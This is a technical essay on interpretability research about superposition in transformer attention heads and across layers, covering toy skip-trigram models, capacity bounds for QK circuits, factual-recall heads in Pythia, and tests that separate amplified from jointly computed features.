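However, one head is enough if it has at least four dimensions. The head attends equally to both signal tokens in the context, and for each one its OV circuit adds 2 points to every pair that contains the token once and 3 points to the pair that contains it twice. For the context "3…4 0", the pair 3 and 4 gets 2 + 2 = 4 points, 3 and 3 gets 3, 4 and 4 gets 3, and no other pair gets more than 2. If both signal tokens are 3, the pair 3 and 3 gets 6 points and no other pair gets more than 4. A real head would average these contributions rather than add them, which halves every score and changes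 nothing else. The head needs four dimensions because the lists of points for the four possible signal tokens are linearly independent.

The researchers analyzed a two-head model with five dimensions per head. Either head could have done the whole job, but training still divided it between them. The sharing in this model is therefore not evidence that heads were scarce.

Scarcity is a more plausible explanation when the heads are narrower. The researchers found that two heads with one dimension each could still solve the task perfectly. In that model, the contributions of four signal tokens have to pass through just two numbers, so there is a shortage of dimensions inside the heads. But the researchers suspected that crowding within heads and sharing between heads might both be involved. In the narrowest models, they sometimes found heads that spread their attention over several tokens, which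 they could not easily explain. They also never varied how rare or important the signal tokens were, although sparsity is central to the neuron theory. One of them later accepted that interference between heads and spreading a job over several heads are not enough for true superposition.

### Sharing without compression in neurons

Chan argues that researchers should distinguish polysemanticity, which they observe, from superposition, which is one theory of its cause. Most of the argument is about neurons, but Chan holds that it also applies to attention heads.

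One of Chan's examples is a layer of ReLU neurons that has to multiply two numbers, x and y. A natural method uses the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

Some neurons approximate (x + y)², and others approximate (x − y)². They mix x and y because the calculation requires it. The problem has only two dimensions, and there are more than enough neurons for both. A researcher who varied x and y separately would find neurons that respond to both and might mistake this for superposition. Similarly, Head 1 in the skip-trigram task makes sense as the second half of a conditional, but it is confusing when viewed alone because it lowers the probability of tokens that are sometimes correct.

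A toy model of neurons has also falsely appeared to compute in superposition. The model had 50 neurons but seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions, because its loss was lower than if it had computed only 50. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced this advantage to the model's noisy residual stream, which had unintentionally mixed the inputs together in the training targets. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared without it.

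None of this shows that superposition is rare. Chan had no concrete demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and thought superposition probably caused a substantial part of the polysemanticity researchers observe.

### Undoing the sharing with a wider layer

If heads share jobs because the layer is too narrow, a wider layer should let each job have its own head. The gated attention block, a modified attention layer, tests this idea on OV-incoherent skip-trigrams.

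Its designers first trained an ordinary layer with four heads on five rules: [0]…[1] → [6], [0]…[2] → [7], [0]…[3] → [8], [0]…[4] → [9] and [0]…[5] → [10]. They counted a rule as belonging to one head if the layer still ranked the right answer first after they removed any combination of the other heads. Four rules passed this test, each with a single head. The remaining rule, [0]…[4] → [9], needed all four heads.

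They then trained a replacement with eight heads to reproduce the first layer's outputs. For each head and each pair of tokens i and j, the replacement computes a gate

g = clamp((query gate at i) × (key gate at j), 0, 1)

The clamp sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The attention weight from i to j is multiplied by g, so a head with a closed gate cannot pass anything between those two tokens.

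Training also penalizes open gates with an "L0.6" penalty, which raises each gate to the power 0.6 and adds up the results across heads. (A final power applied to the sum doesn't change which arrangement has the lower penalty.) One fully open gate gives a sum of 1, two half-open gates give 2 × 0.5^0.6 ≈ 1.32, and four quarter-open gates give about 1.74. The penalty therefore pushes training toward using a single head for each pair of tokens. The scale of the matrices that determine what each head copies is fixed, to stop the replacement from keeping its gates tiny and compensating with large weights elsewhere.

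After training, each of the five rules belonged to one head. For [0]…[4] → [9], the designers could remove any or all of the other seven heads without changing the prediction.

A proponent of head superposition can point out that the theory predicts this. The original layer had more rules than heads, one rule was spread over every head, and a wider layer could hold the same rules separately. The method is also useful in practice because each head of the replacement makes sense on its own.

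The designers built the result into the training by giving the replacement more heads than rules and penalising it for using two heads where one would do. Its success shows that a layer with one rule per head can produce the same behaviour, which nobody had disputed. It doesn't show that the original layer was compressing anything, because the original had four heads and the two-head algorithm could have handled all five rules exactly. The designers did not work out which algorithm the original layer used. They also did not systematically compare the replacement with an ordinary eight-head layer or with a gated layer that had no penalty, so it is unclear whether extra heads alone would have ended the sharing.

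The penalty also misses some arrangements. It applies to heads that connect the same two tokens, so it may do nothing about the OV-coherent model, in which the heads usually attend to different tokens. Or suppose a layer has three copying jobs, each moving twice as much information as one head can carry. Three heads could manage if heads 1 and 2 did the first job, heads 2 and 3 the second, and heads 3 and 1 the third. With six heads, each job could have its own pair. Both layers open two gates at a time, so the penalty is the same for both. Bushnaq and colleagues suggested that a need to move more information might explain why several heads copy from the previous token, so this case may occur in real models.

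### Facts that heads add up

The examples so far come from toy tasks. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) initially hoped to find head superposition in a trained language model but reached a different explanation. They studied how Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Their data set contained 106 prompts with ten kinds of relation, including countries, sports and capital cities.

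They had a theoretical reason to expect superposition. A model probably stores more kinds of fact than it has heads, so it might use different combinations of heads for different kinds. In their example, two heads, X and Y, do three jobs, A, B and C. Head X writes +1 for A, +2 for B and −2 for C. Head Y writes +1 for A, −2 for B and +2 for C. The context determines which heads are active.

| Context calls for | Active heads | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
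|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X and Y | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | X | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| C | Y | 1 | −2 | 2 |

The right answer always has the highest score, but in contexts B and C an unwanted point for A remains, which is a form of interference. In context A, the heads' unwanted outputs for B and C cancel.

For heads to combine like this in factual recall, the relation in the prompt would have to control which fact they extract. To see what the heads did instead, Chughtai and colleagues used direct logit attribution. The final logits are almost a linear function of the residual stream, so the researchers could calculate how much each head added to the logit of "Italy". They could also separate what each head took from the subject, "The Colosseum", from what it took from the relation, "is in the country of".

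They found four mechanisms. "Subject heads" draw mainly on the subject and raise the logits of facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". "Relation heads" draw mainly on the relation and raise the logits of many possible answers, here countries, whatever the subject is. The researchers assigned a head to one of these two groups if its average contribution from the subject or the relation was more than ten times its contribution from the other. "Mixed heads" draw on both. The MLP layers raise the logits of many answers of the right kind, much as relation heads do. "Italy" gets the highest logit because it is both a fact about the Colosseum and a country.

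The subject heads did not select the fact the prompt asked for. Some of them raised "basketball" even when the prompt asked which country Michael Jordan was from. The researchers found only a handful of cases where the relation changed how strongly a subject head attended to the subject, all involving countries.

Chughtai and colleagues call a computation additive if it meets three conditions. First, several components each directly raise the right answer's logit above the average. Second, their outputs differ in kind, which excludes components that merely repeat one another. Third, their combined outputs give the right answer the highest logit, even if not every component does so alone.

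A model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6 illustrates the idea. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a fixed offset gives "false" a lead of 1.5. The number 12 scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the answer is "true". Both 8 and 9 score 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the answer is "false". The two circuits work on the same question, but neither is overloaded, and there are no errors to cancel.

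All four mechanisms mattered in the language model. Subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These figures leave out a few components that lowered the logit. When the researchers removed one mechanism's direct contribution to the output, the model's loss rose for each of the eight relations they tested. The increase ranged from 11% (for relation heads on questions about the nutrients in foods) to 714% (for MLP layers on questions about professors' universities).

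This is good evidence that heads in a language model can cooperate on a task without superposition. It is weaker evidence about the layer as a whole, because direct logit attribution measures only what a head contributes to these answers, and the same head may have unrelated jobs elsewhere. One relation head raised the logits of both sports and countries, although Chughtai and colleagues thought it might simply deal with places, since "basketball" can be the start of "basketball stadium". Their account also fit less well in a larger model, Pythia-6.9b, where some relation heads did favour the right answer. Blocking attention from the relation to the subject removed this preference in the head they tested, so an earlier head had probably moved facts about the subject onto the relation's tokens. They still thought it was worth looking for head superposition in other tasks.

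### A checklist for shared work

Several heads may contribute to one behaviour because of redundancy, plain addition, composition or superposition. More than one of these may apply to the same heads. The following questions help tell them apart.

1. Do the heads write nearly the same output, and does the answer survive when one of them is missing? If so, they are at least partly redundant. Simply deleting a head can mislead, because later parts of a model often compensate for the loss. Chughtai and colleagues therefore removed only the direct path from a component to the output.

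2. Does each head raise the right answer without help from the others, while its other effects differ from theirs? This is plain addition, as in factual recall. Removing one head weakens the answer but does not expose an error that the head had been cancelling.

3. Does one head change what a later head reads? This is composition in sequence. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, a tool for inspecting attention heads, describe a case in Claude Haiku 3.5. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an apparently irrelevant "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian organisation and had written features related to Zambia there. Looking at the later head alone, one could not have explained its attention.

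4. Do the heads carry out different steps of an algorithm that the layer has enough heads to run? This is composition in parallel, and the two-head skip-trigram solution is the model case. It is easy to mistake for superposition because one head may cancel another's output. Ruling it out requires knowing the algorithm, or at least the smallest number of heads that could do the job.

5. Do the same heads also have other, unrelated jobs? Superposition requires this, but a head can have several jobs without sharing any of them. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended between the two parts of a year such as 1776, between the pieces of long words, and from one line break to the previous one. They proposed splitting such a head into several, one per job, and checking that together they reproduce the original. Another head seemed to have many jobs, including picking answers to multiple-choice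 questions and classifying sentiment, but their best guess was that it had one general job: finding content that the model had already marked as relevant.

6. Are there more jobs than the layer could keep apart, given both its number of heads and their dimensions? If so, jobs that share heads should interfere when they occur together, and the errors should shrink as the layer gets wider. The comparison needs a wider layer trained in the ordinary way, since a penalty on sharing would separate the jobs whether or not the original layer was short of space.

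## The case that attention needs a theory of its own

The main argument for a separate theory is that the toy theory covers the information a head moves but not how the head selects which tokens to read. The 2022 toy model shows how many features a vector can hold. The model that compresses five heads into two doesn't cover selection either, because its attention patterns are supplied rather than computed. Nobody can tell whether a layer is short of space without knowing how many attention features it could keep apart.

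### Interference between pairs of features

Suppose the residual stream at the query token is a sum of feature directions, r = Σₐ xₐwₐ, and the stream at the key token is t = Σ_b y_b w_b, where xₐ and y_b are the features' strengths. Write Ω for the QK circuit's matrix, W_QᵀW_K. Written out over pairs of features, the score is

s = rᵀΩt = Σₐ,b xₐ y_b (wₐᵀ Ω w_b)

If ten features are active at each token, this sum has 100 terms. Reading one feature in the toy model involves only the ten active in a single vector.

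Now suppose the head should respond when feature 1 is in the query and feature 2 is in the key. The simplest choice is Ω = w₁w₂ᵀ, which gives

s = (w₁·r)(w₂·t)

With perpendicular directions, the score is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. If the directions overlap by 0.2, unrelated features in both the query and the key add only 0.04, but the right feature in the query and an unrelated one in the key add 0.2.

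Negative overlap is harmless in the toy model because of the ReLU, but in attention it can produce false matches. If feature 3 points opposite to feature 1 and feature 4 points opposite to feature 2, a query with feature 3 and a key with feature 4 score (−1)(−1) = 1. A true match between features 1 and 2 gets the same score, so no threshold can separate the two cases.

Adding attention changes the geometry in a trained toy model. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* attached a QK circuit and a softmax to the 2022 network and trained them together. Without the head, 20 features in 10 dimensions formed ten opposite pairs, as the neuron theory predicts. When the head had to attend to one particular pair of features, those two were no longer in opposite pairs and were instead at right angles to all the others. The paper attributes this change to the penalty on reconstruction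 errors, not to false matches.

### Competition between tokens

Because of the softmax, only the differences between scores matter. An error that raises every token's score equally does nothing, but an error at one token changes all the weights:

∂Aᵢⱼ/∂sᵢₖ = Aᵢⱼ(δⱼₖ − Aᵢₖ)

Here δⱼₖ is 1 if j and k are the same token and 0 otherwise. Raising the score of token k therefore reduces every other token's weight in proportion to its current value. A feature at an irrelevant token can reduce how much the head copies of a feature at a relevant token, even if the two have perpendicular directions.

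The damage also depends on the length of the text. If the right token's score is higher than all the others by g, and the others are equal, the right token's weight among ℓ tokens is

1 / (1 + (ℓ − 1)e^(−g))

With g = 5, the right token gets 91% of the attention among 16 tokens but only 13% among 1,000. Increasing g to 10 raises its share among 1,000 tokens to 96%. The toy model has no equivalent of ℓ.

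Like a ReLU, the softmax can filter out noise, because a large enough gap between the right token's score and the others makes the wrong tokens' weights negligible. Without the softmax, according to *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025), retrieval noise grows in proportion to the number of stored items and shrinks only as keys get wider. But the softmax can't output all zeros, as a ReLU can when nothing passes its threshold. As Wang (2026) points out in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, the weights must sum to one even if no token is relevant. Trained models put the unwanted weight on a fixed token, usually the first, and make the vector they copy from it small.

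Wang trained models with 10 to 350 million parameters and gave some of them an extra, empty option that could absorb attention. The option lowered the loss by 0.0185 nats (the unit of the training loss) in the smallest models and by 0.0052 nats at 124 million parameters. At 350 million, the estimate was too noisy to interpret.

Wang also argues that the toy theory is incomplete even for what a head moves. A weighted average copies interference along with the wanted feature, and the head has no threshold to remove it. Gates that could shrink individual copied vectors lowered the loss by a further 0.008 to 0.009 nats at 350 million parameters. These gains are small, and because they measure the benefit of filtering, they are only indirect evidence of how much superposition was present.

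### What a head's rank allows

A 64-dimensional head is limited to 64 independent pairs because the rank of Ω is at most d_head, the head's number of dimensions. If the features are perpendicular and no feature belongs to more than one pair, each pair uses one dimension.

Pairs that share features can require much less rank than pairs that don't. The matrix (w₁ + w₂)(w₃ + w₄)ᵀ has rank 1 but covers four pairs, because it responds when the query contains feature 1 or 2 and the key contains feature 3 or 4. The rank a head needs therefore depends on how the pairs overlap as well as on how many there are.

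### One pair per parameter

An attention head can check far more than d_head unrelated feature pairs if small errors are acceptable. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* (Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, 2024), a set of working notes, describes how to build such a head. Given a list of feature pairs, the head's score for any two tokens should equal the number of listed pairs present, to within a small error.

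The design assumes that each feature is either on or off, that the feature directions are random and therefore nearly perpendicular, and that only a few features are active at any token. The width of the residual stream is denoted d_resid.

1. Add up one rank-1 matrix for every listed pair: Ω̂ = Σ wₐw_bᵀ. This sum may have a much higher rank than the head allows.

2. Choose a random subspace with d_head dimensions and project one side of Ω̂ onto it. This brings the rank down to d_head.

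3. Multiply by d_resid/d_head, because the projection has shrunk every direction. A listed pair now contributes about 1 to the score again.

The noise comes from all the listed pairs that are absent. On the side without the projection, two unrelated directions have a dot product of about 1/√d_resid. On the other side, the projection and rescaling raise this to about 1/√d_head. Each absent pair therefore contributes about 1/√(d_resid·d_head), with a random sign. Random signs mostly cancel, so N pairs together contribute about

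√(N / (d_resid·d_head))

This stays below the signal of 1 as long as N is below d_resid × d_head, apart from logarithmic factors. That is roughly one pair for each parameter in the head's query or key matrix. Half-matches also limit each feature to at most about d_head pairs, because each half-match contributes up to 1/√d_head.

In the smallest GPT-2 model, d_resid is 768 and d_head is 64, so the limit is about 49,000 pairs, compared with 64 for the error-free design. But at 49,000 pairs the noise is as large as the signal. Keeping the noise to a tenth of the signal reduces the limit to about 490 pairs. If ten features are active at each token, the noise is ten times larger and the limit falls to about five pairs. The simple design would handle 64 pairs at about the same noise level, because it needs no projection. Vaintrob and colleagues acknowledge that their designs have high interference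 at modest widths, and they expect trained networks to learn better versions.

The argument is also heuristic. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) later turned part of the notes into formal proofs, but that part concerns MLP layers.

How much a head can do also depends on what counts as success. A reader of the notes objected that a head rarely needs an exact count and often only has to give the right token the highest score. Two dimensions are then enough to find a repeated word in a vocabulary of any size, ignoring rounding. The head places each word at its own point on a circle, and the dot product is highest when two words match. Vaintrob and colleagues replied that this works because a token can be only one word, whereas many features can be present at once. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) likewise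 found that the capacity of a simple memory depends sharply on how retrieval is defined.

A list of feature pairs may not be the right description of a head. If the pairs form 64 groups, each linking any of 96 query features to any of 96 key features, the same kind of estimate allows about 590,000 pairs. A head that attends to tokens sharing features with the current one can check even more pairs, because a single matrix close to the identity covers every feature at once. A head could learn this rule one feature at a time, since the sum of wₐwₐᵀ over enough random features approaches a multiple of the identity. Vaintrob and colleagues took such cases as a sign that their description of the QK circuit was incomplete. Counting pairs can overstate what a layer has to do, as counting skip-trigrams did in the May 2023 experiment.

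### Why several small heads can beat one large head

In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Micah Adler works out how much interference a layer avoids by splitting its key dimensions among several heads. The task has m items, each with a fixed d_resid-dimensional embedding, and a fixed list of m′ relations of the form "item i should attend to item j". For any subset of the items given as context, the layer must find which of the items present each one should attend to. The goal is to minimise the total key dimension, D = h × d_head, where h is the number of heads.

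The lower bound comes from counting. The query and key matrices contain 2·d_resid·D numbers. If each holds b useful bits, the layer has at most 2^(2b·d_resid·D) distinct settings, and it needs a different one for every possible list of m′ relations. This gives

D ≥ constant × (m′/d_resid) × log(m²/m′)

Specifying a list of 4,096 relations among 4,096 items takes at least 49,000 bits. With 512-dimensional embeddings and one useful bit per weight, D must be at least 48. This bound holds no matter how the layer combines its heads. Adler also proves a version for weights of unlimited precision, provided the weights stay bounded and the scores of real and absent relations differ by a fixed margin.

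Adler's matching construction handles the case where every item has exactly one target. Each target gets a random "signature", a list of d_head entries, each +1 or −1. An item's key is its own signature, and its query is its target's signature. The right pair scores d_head because all the entries agree, while a wrong pair scores around √d_head in size because its agreements and disagreements mostly cancel.

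If every item had its own dimension in the embedding, one head with about log m dimensions would be enough. With more items than dimensions, the head first has to work out which item it is looking at, and the overlap between embeddings mixes in traces of other items. These traces carry other signatures into the score. If a head is responsible for B items, the noise is about

(B/d_resid) × √(d_head·log m)

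Splitting the items among heads reduces B. A head has no signatures for items outside its own group, so traces of those items interfere little. The table shows the calculation for the same 4,096 items, with 512-dimensional embeddings, a total key dimension of 512, and the unknown constant in the noise formula set to 1.

| Heads | Items per head | Dimensions per head (signal) | Noise | Noise ÷ signal |
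|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 512 | 522 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 2,048 | 256 | 185 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 128 | 65 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 512 | 64 | 23 | 0.36 |

A single head's signal is lost in noise, but eight heads with the same total size separate right pairs from wrong ones. With more than eight heads, the signatures become so short that chance agreement between them becomes the main source of noise. In general, this construction needs a total key dimension of about (m/d_resid) log m with many heads, which matches the lower bound, and about (m/d_resid)² log m with one. Adler notes that the second figure applies only to single heads built this way, and that a cleverer design might need a smaller dimension.

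The advantage also depends on a nonlinearity between heads. If the layer added the heads' scores, eight heads would be equivalent to one large head, and all the noise would return. Adler's main model compares only the highest score from any head with a threshold, so the other heads don't contribute.

A second version applies a softmax in each head and adds up the attention weights. Its construction needs an extra factor of log m, because the score gap has to outweigh all the competing tokens. It also needs a context whose length is at least comparable to the number of heads. Each head's weights must sum to 1, so the heads that aren't responsible for an item still give every token a weight of roughly 1/ℓ, and in a short context these weights add up to a false match.

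### What training finds

The constructions so far use weights that researchers chose by hand, and the lower bound applies to any weights at all. To see whether training reaches similar solutions, Adler trained the simplified layer on random one-target tasks with frozen random embeddings. Accuracy jumped from poor to nearly perfect within a narrow range of D. The smallest total key dimension that worked was close to

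1.19 × (m log m)/d_resid

The best number of heads rose with the ratio of items to embedding dimensions. The heads in the most efficient layers were small, with a median of 11 dimensions. For 4,096 items in 512 dimensions, the fitted formula gives a total of about 79, well below the 512 in the table.

The most realistic test used a full transformer block and the frozen embeddings of 6,144 common tokens from GPT-2. Each example contained a query token and 16 pairs of tokens, with each pair summed into one vector. The block had to recall which token a fixed rule assigned to the query, find the pair containing that token, and output its partner. All the information was in one position, so the task never required attention to two positions at once.

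With several heads, accuracy approached 100% at a total key dimension of 512. With one head, some runs failed completely, and the others stayed at about 81% no matter how large the head was. Too many heads also lowered accuracy when D was only 64.

This is good evidence that crowded embeddings make several heads useful in trained layers. But the embeddings were frozen, so training couldn't rearrange the features to suit a single head. In the toy model with a learned embedding, the features that mattered to the head did move away from the others. Adler argues that the lower bound limits how much learned embeddings can help, but the bound applies to the total key dimension, so learned embeddings might still remove the advantage of having many heads.

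No experiment has shown that training finds the pair-matching design that Vaintrob and colleagues built by hand. When the toy head in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* had more pairs than dimensions, it couldn't tell apart the pairs that shared its weakest direction, and could match a query feature from one with a key feature from another. The hand-built design spreads the noise evenly over all pairs. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the hand-built design treats all pairs as equally important, and the toy experiment's default settings have each feature present about half the time, which is too often for the neuron theory to predict much useful superposition.

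Both lines of work also cover only one layer, and small errors can accumulate over several. *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrected an earlier scheme for packing many circuits into one network because its errors grew too large over multiple layers.

### Pairs in place of features

Those who favour direct transfer can reply that this is still the theory of superposition, with pairs of features in place of single features. The algebra supports this reply, because one can treat the pair (a, b) as a single feature whose direction is the matrix wₐw_bᵀ, in a space with d_resid² dimensions. The score is then an ordinary linear readout, and the overlap between the pairs (a, b) and (c, d) is (wₐ·w_c)(w_b·w_d). If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, a given pair is present with probability p², so pairs are sparser than features.

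The limit on pairs in a QK circuit also has the same form as the limit on facts in a simple associative memory, although such a memory does not choose between tokens. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) found that these memories can store about as many associations as they have parameters, up to logarithmic factors. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) made this precise for a d × d matrix, which can hold p associations until p log p reaches d²/2.

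This reply works well for the pair-matching design, but it doesn't support the hypothesis that one attention feature is spread over several heads. In Adler's construction, eight heads hold 4,096 relations, and each relation belongs to exactly one head. The superposition is in the embeddings and inside each head, and spreading a relation over several heads would not reduce it.

A new theory would have to explain something that doesn't follow from replacing features with pairs. One possible criterion is the decoder, the function that recovers features from a vector. Shi and colleagues sort results on superposition partly by this function. In the family closest to the toy model, the decoder applies the same nonlinearity to each output separately. A softmax doesn't fit that family because each weight depends on the scores of all the other tokens.

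By this standard, the pair-matching design extends the old theory, since its capacity estimate concerns scores before the softmax. Adler's main model does too, since it compares each pair's best score with a fixed threshold. Adler's softmax result comes closest to something new, because its guarantee depends on the length of the context. But it leaves out the OV circuit and treats the attention weights as the layer's final output.

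Nobody yet has a complete theory of superposition in attention. Such a theory would use the size and number of the heads, the frequency of each pair of features and the length of the context to predict which attention features share a head and which are divided among several. It would also account for what the heads copy. Existing results suggest a test that could distinguish a theory of attention from the neuron theory. If competition between tokens matters as much as the formulas imply, a crowded head should make more errors in longer texts, even when the number of features at each token stays the same.

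## The case for features spread across layers, and the simpler explanation

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) argued that it is quite natural for layers in a deep transformer to share a computation, even though they run one after another, because the residual stream lets successive layers work almost in parallel. Sharing is easier to picture among the heads in an attention layer, which run side by side.

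### Two layers as nearly parallel branches

Let r be the residual stream before two successive MLP layers, and let f and g be the functions that the two layers compute. Leaving out the attention layer between them, the stream after both layers is

r + f(r) + g(r + f(r))

If the second layer read only r, the total would be r + f(r) + g(r), which is the output of a single layer with the neurons of both. The actual total differs only in that g reads r + f(r), which lets the earlier layer influence the later one. For any computation in which g doesn't use f's output, the two layers work in parallel.

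A circuit that takes one step can have some of its neurons in one layer and the rest in the next. Lindsey and colleagues thought this might be natural when a model has more layers than the circuit has steps. In a model with 100 layers, a two-step circuit could use any of 4,950 pairs of layers, and the neurons for one step need not all be in the same layer.

Suppose a feature should be 1 when exactly one of three input features is present, and 0 otherwise. Let n be the number of inputs present, which any layer can read from the stream by adding up the three inputs. The feature equals

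n + ReLU(n − 2) − 2 ReLU(n − 1)

This takes two neurons, one for each ReLU. Each neuron needs only n as input, so they can be in different layers. The table shows the feature value that a later layer would read if the first neuron computes ReLU(n − 2) and the second computes ReLU(n − 1).

| Inputs present | Before either layer | After the first layer | After the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
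| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Neither layer computes the feature alone, and the values between the two layers match neither the feature nor the number of inputs.

Splitting a computation across layers also delays its result. The feature isn't ready until the last contributing layer has run, so any circuit that depends on it has to start later. The argument is therefore strongest for short circuits with layers to spare, and weaker for features that feed into long chains of further steps.

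### Sharing neurons as well as layers

Using two neurons for one feature divides the labour between them, but superposition would also require the neurons in different layers to represent more features than there are neurons.

A commenter on *A List of 45 Mech Interp Project Ideas from Apollo Research*, a post from an AI safety organisation, doubted that the idea of features spread across layers made sense. The commenter argued that superposition is a property of the space in which a network represents features, not of the neurons in a layer, and so found it unclear what an experiment could show.

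The reply described a network that one could build by hand. It starts from a known design for a single MLP layer that takes d sparse on-or-off features and computes the AND of every pair, using only d neurons. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so each neuron has to take part in many of them. The network then spreads this one layer over many:

1. Divide the residual stream into two perpendicular parts, one for the input features and one for the results.
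2. Assign each neuron of the original layer to a randomly chosen MLP layer.

No layer writes to the part of the stream that the neurons read, so every neuron receives the same input as it would in the single layer. After the last layer, the stream contains the same results, with the same errors. Before that, each result is missing the contributions of some neurons. Halfway through a ten-layer network, about half of the neurons have not run, and a dictionary trained on the stream at that point would probably find half-computed values that don't correspond to anything in particular.

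Spreading the neurons out doesn't make the errors accumulate either. *Circuits in Superposition 2* explains that a network has to reduce the noise from superposition only if it has more than one computational layer. This network has many physical layers but performs only one step of computation.

The construction is an answer to the commenter because its superposition is in the neurons that do the computing. But it only shows that this is possible, and it depends on keeping inputs and results perfectly separate, whereas in a trained model later layers read much of what earlier layers write.

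### A neuron that needs the residual stream

In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic described a related case in a model they had trained with one MLP layer. They had penalised active neurons during training, hoping that each remaining neuron would have a single meaning. But one rarely active neuron responded mainly to three unrelated things: the "'s" in "it's", the slash in "and/", and the "of" in "many of" or "some of". No other neuron was active to tell the three cases apart, yet the model made sensible predictions for each.

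It could do so because the neuron's output is added to a residual stream that still contains other information, such as the current token. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the neuron adds 5 points each to "not", "or" and "them" as the next word. After "it's", the rest of the stream adds 3 points to "not" and subtracts 4 from each of the others. The totals are 8, 1 and 1, so the model predicts "not". After "some of", the same neuron can help the model predict "them".

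The researchers described the neuron as "in superposition with the residual stream" and suggested that this might be an example of a more general problem, cross-layer superposition. But the model had only one MLP layer, so the neuron worked in combination with whatever the embedding and the attention layer had put into the stream, not with neurons in another MLP layer. Training with the penalty also favored relying on the stream more than ordinary training would.

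They then trained a model in which the MLP's output replaced the residual stream instead of being added to it. This made the model much worse, but some neurons still had several meanings. One neuron was weakly active on personal pronouns and strongly active on the "m" of "diplomacy", and the model predicted words such as "was" in the first case and "acy" in the second. The strength of the activation distinguished the two cases. A neuron with several meanings can therefore be useful without information from the residual stream, so finding one doesn't show that it shares its features with another part of the model.

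### Thirteen features or three

A feature can also appear at many layers because one layer computed it and the residual stream carried it forward. In a hypothetical example from Lindsey and colleagues, features 1 and 2 are present by layer L, and the MLPs in layers L+2 and L+3 combine them into feature 3, for instance with an AND. All three features are still present at layer L+4.

| Layer | Features present | Entries in that layer's dictionary |
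|---|---|---|
| L | 1, 2 | 2 |
| L+1 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| L+2 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| L+3 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| L+4 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |

Training a separate dictionary at each layer would yield 13 features. A causal diagram would need ten arrows linking features to themselves at the next layer, and four more to show features 1 and 2 producing feature 3 at two layers. An ideal dictionary shared by all the layers would contain three features, and its diagram would need two arrows, from features 1 and 2 to feature 3. Lindsey and colleagues warned that such a simplified diagram probably differs from the causal steps in the model itself.

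In this example, two layers jointly compute feature 3, but that hardly affects the count. There would still be 13 entries if layer L+2 had computed all of feature 3, and 12 if layer L+3 had. Almost all the duplication comes from features that the stream carries forward, so finding the same feature at many layers is weak evidence about how many layers computed it.

Some definitions of cross-layer superposition don't distinguish the two cases. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) defines the term as a few features, active at the same time in several layers, encoding one concept. Read literally, this definition includes the five copies of feature 1, although no layer after L had to do anything to produce them.

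In another version of the simpler explanation, one layer computes a feature weakly, and a later layer detects it and writes more of it. The feature then grows from layer to layer, much as it would if several layers were computing it jointly. When Lindsey and colleagues trained crosscoders and saw features form gradually, they named this amplification as a possible alternative to cross-layer superposition. More than one explanation may hold in the same model. *fmxcoders* (2026), a paper on dictionaries that cover several layers, lists features that emerge in stages, features that persist and features that parallel MLPs build jointly.

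### What each explanation predicts

Suppose that on some input a feature reaches a strength of 3 after layer 9.

- If the stream carries it forward, layer 5 writes all 3 units and layer 9 adds nothing.
- If layer 9 amplifies it, layer 5 writes 1 unit, and layer 9 detects that unit and adds 2 more.
- If the layers compute it jointly, layer 5 writes 1 unit and layer 9 writes 2, each using information that was in the stream before layer 5.

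Researchers could remove what one layer writes for this feature and let the later layers run again on the changed stream.

| Explanation | Strength between layers 5 and 9 | Final strength without layer 5's part | Final strength without layer 9's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried forward | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Amplified | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Computed jointly | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Researchers can distinguish amplification from joint computation only if they remove the earlier layer's part and run the later layer again. If they hold layer 9's output fixed at its original value, the amplified feature also ends at 2, and the two explanations look the same. Removing only a component's direct effect on the output, as Chughtai and colleagues did with attention heads, would therefore hide the difference. But if the later layers run again and compensate for the missing part, a feature could look jointly computed when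 it isn't.

Repeating the test on many inputs would help. Removing one of the layers that jointly compute a feature should change which inputs the feature responds to. In the exactly-one-of-three example, removing the first neuron causes an error only when all three inputs are present, while removing the second causes errors when two or three are present. Removing an amplifier should weaken the feature by a similar proportion on every input.

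The values at intermediate layers should differ in the same way. A feature that later layers only amplify is already correct except for its scale, so its intermediate strength should rise and fall with its final strength across inputs. A jointly computed feature should be wrong on some inputs and right on others until the last contributing layer has run. Testing this requires many inputs, because on any single input a partial value of 1 fits both explanations.

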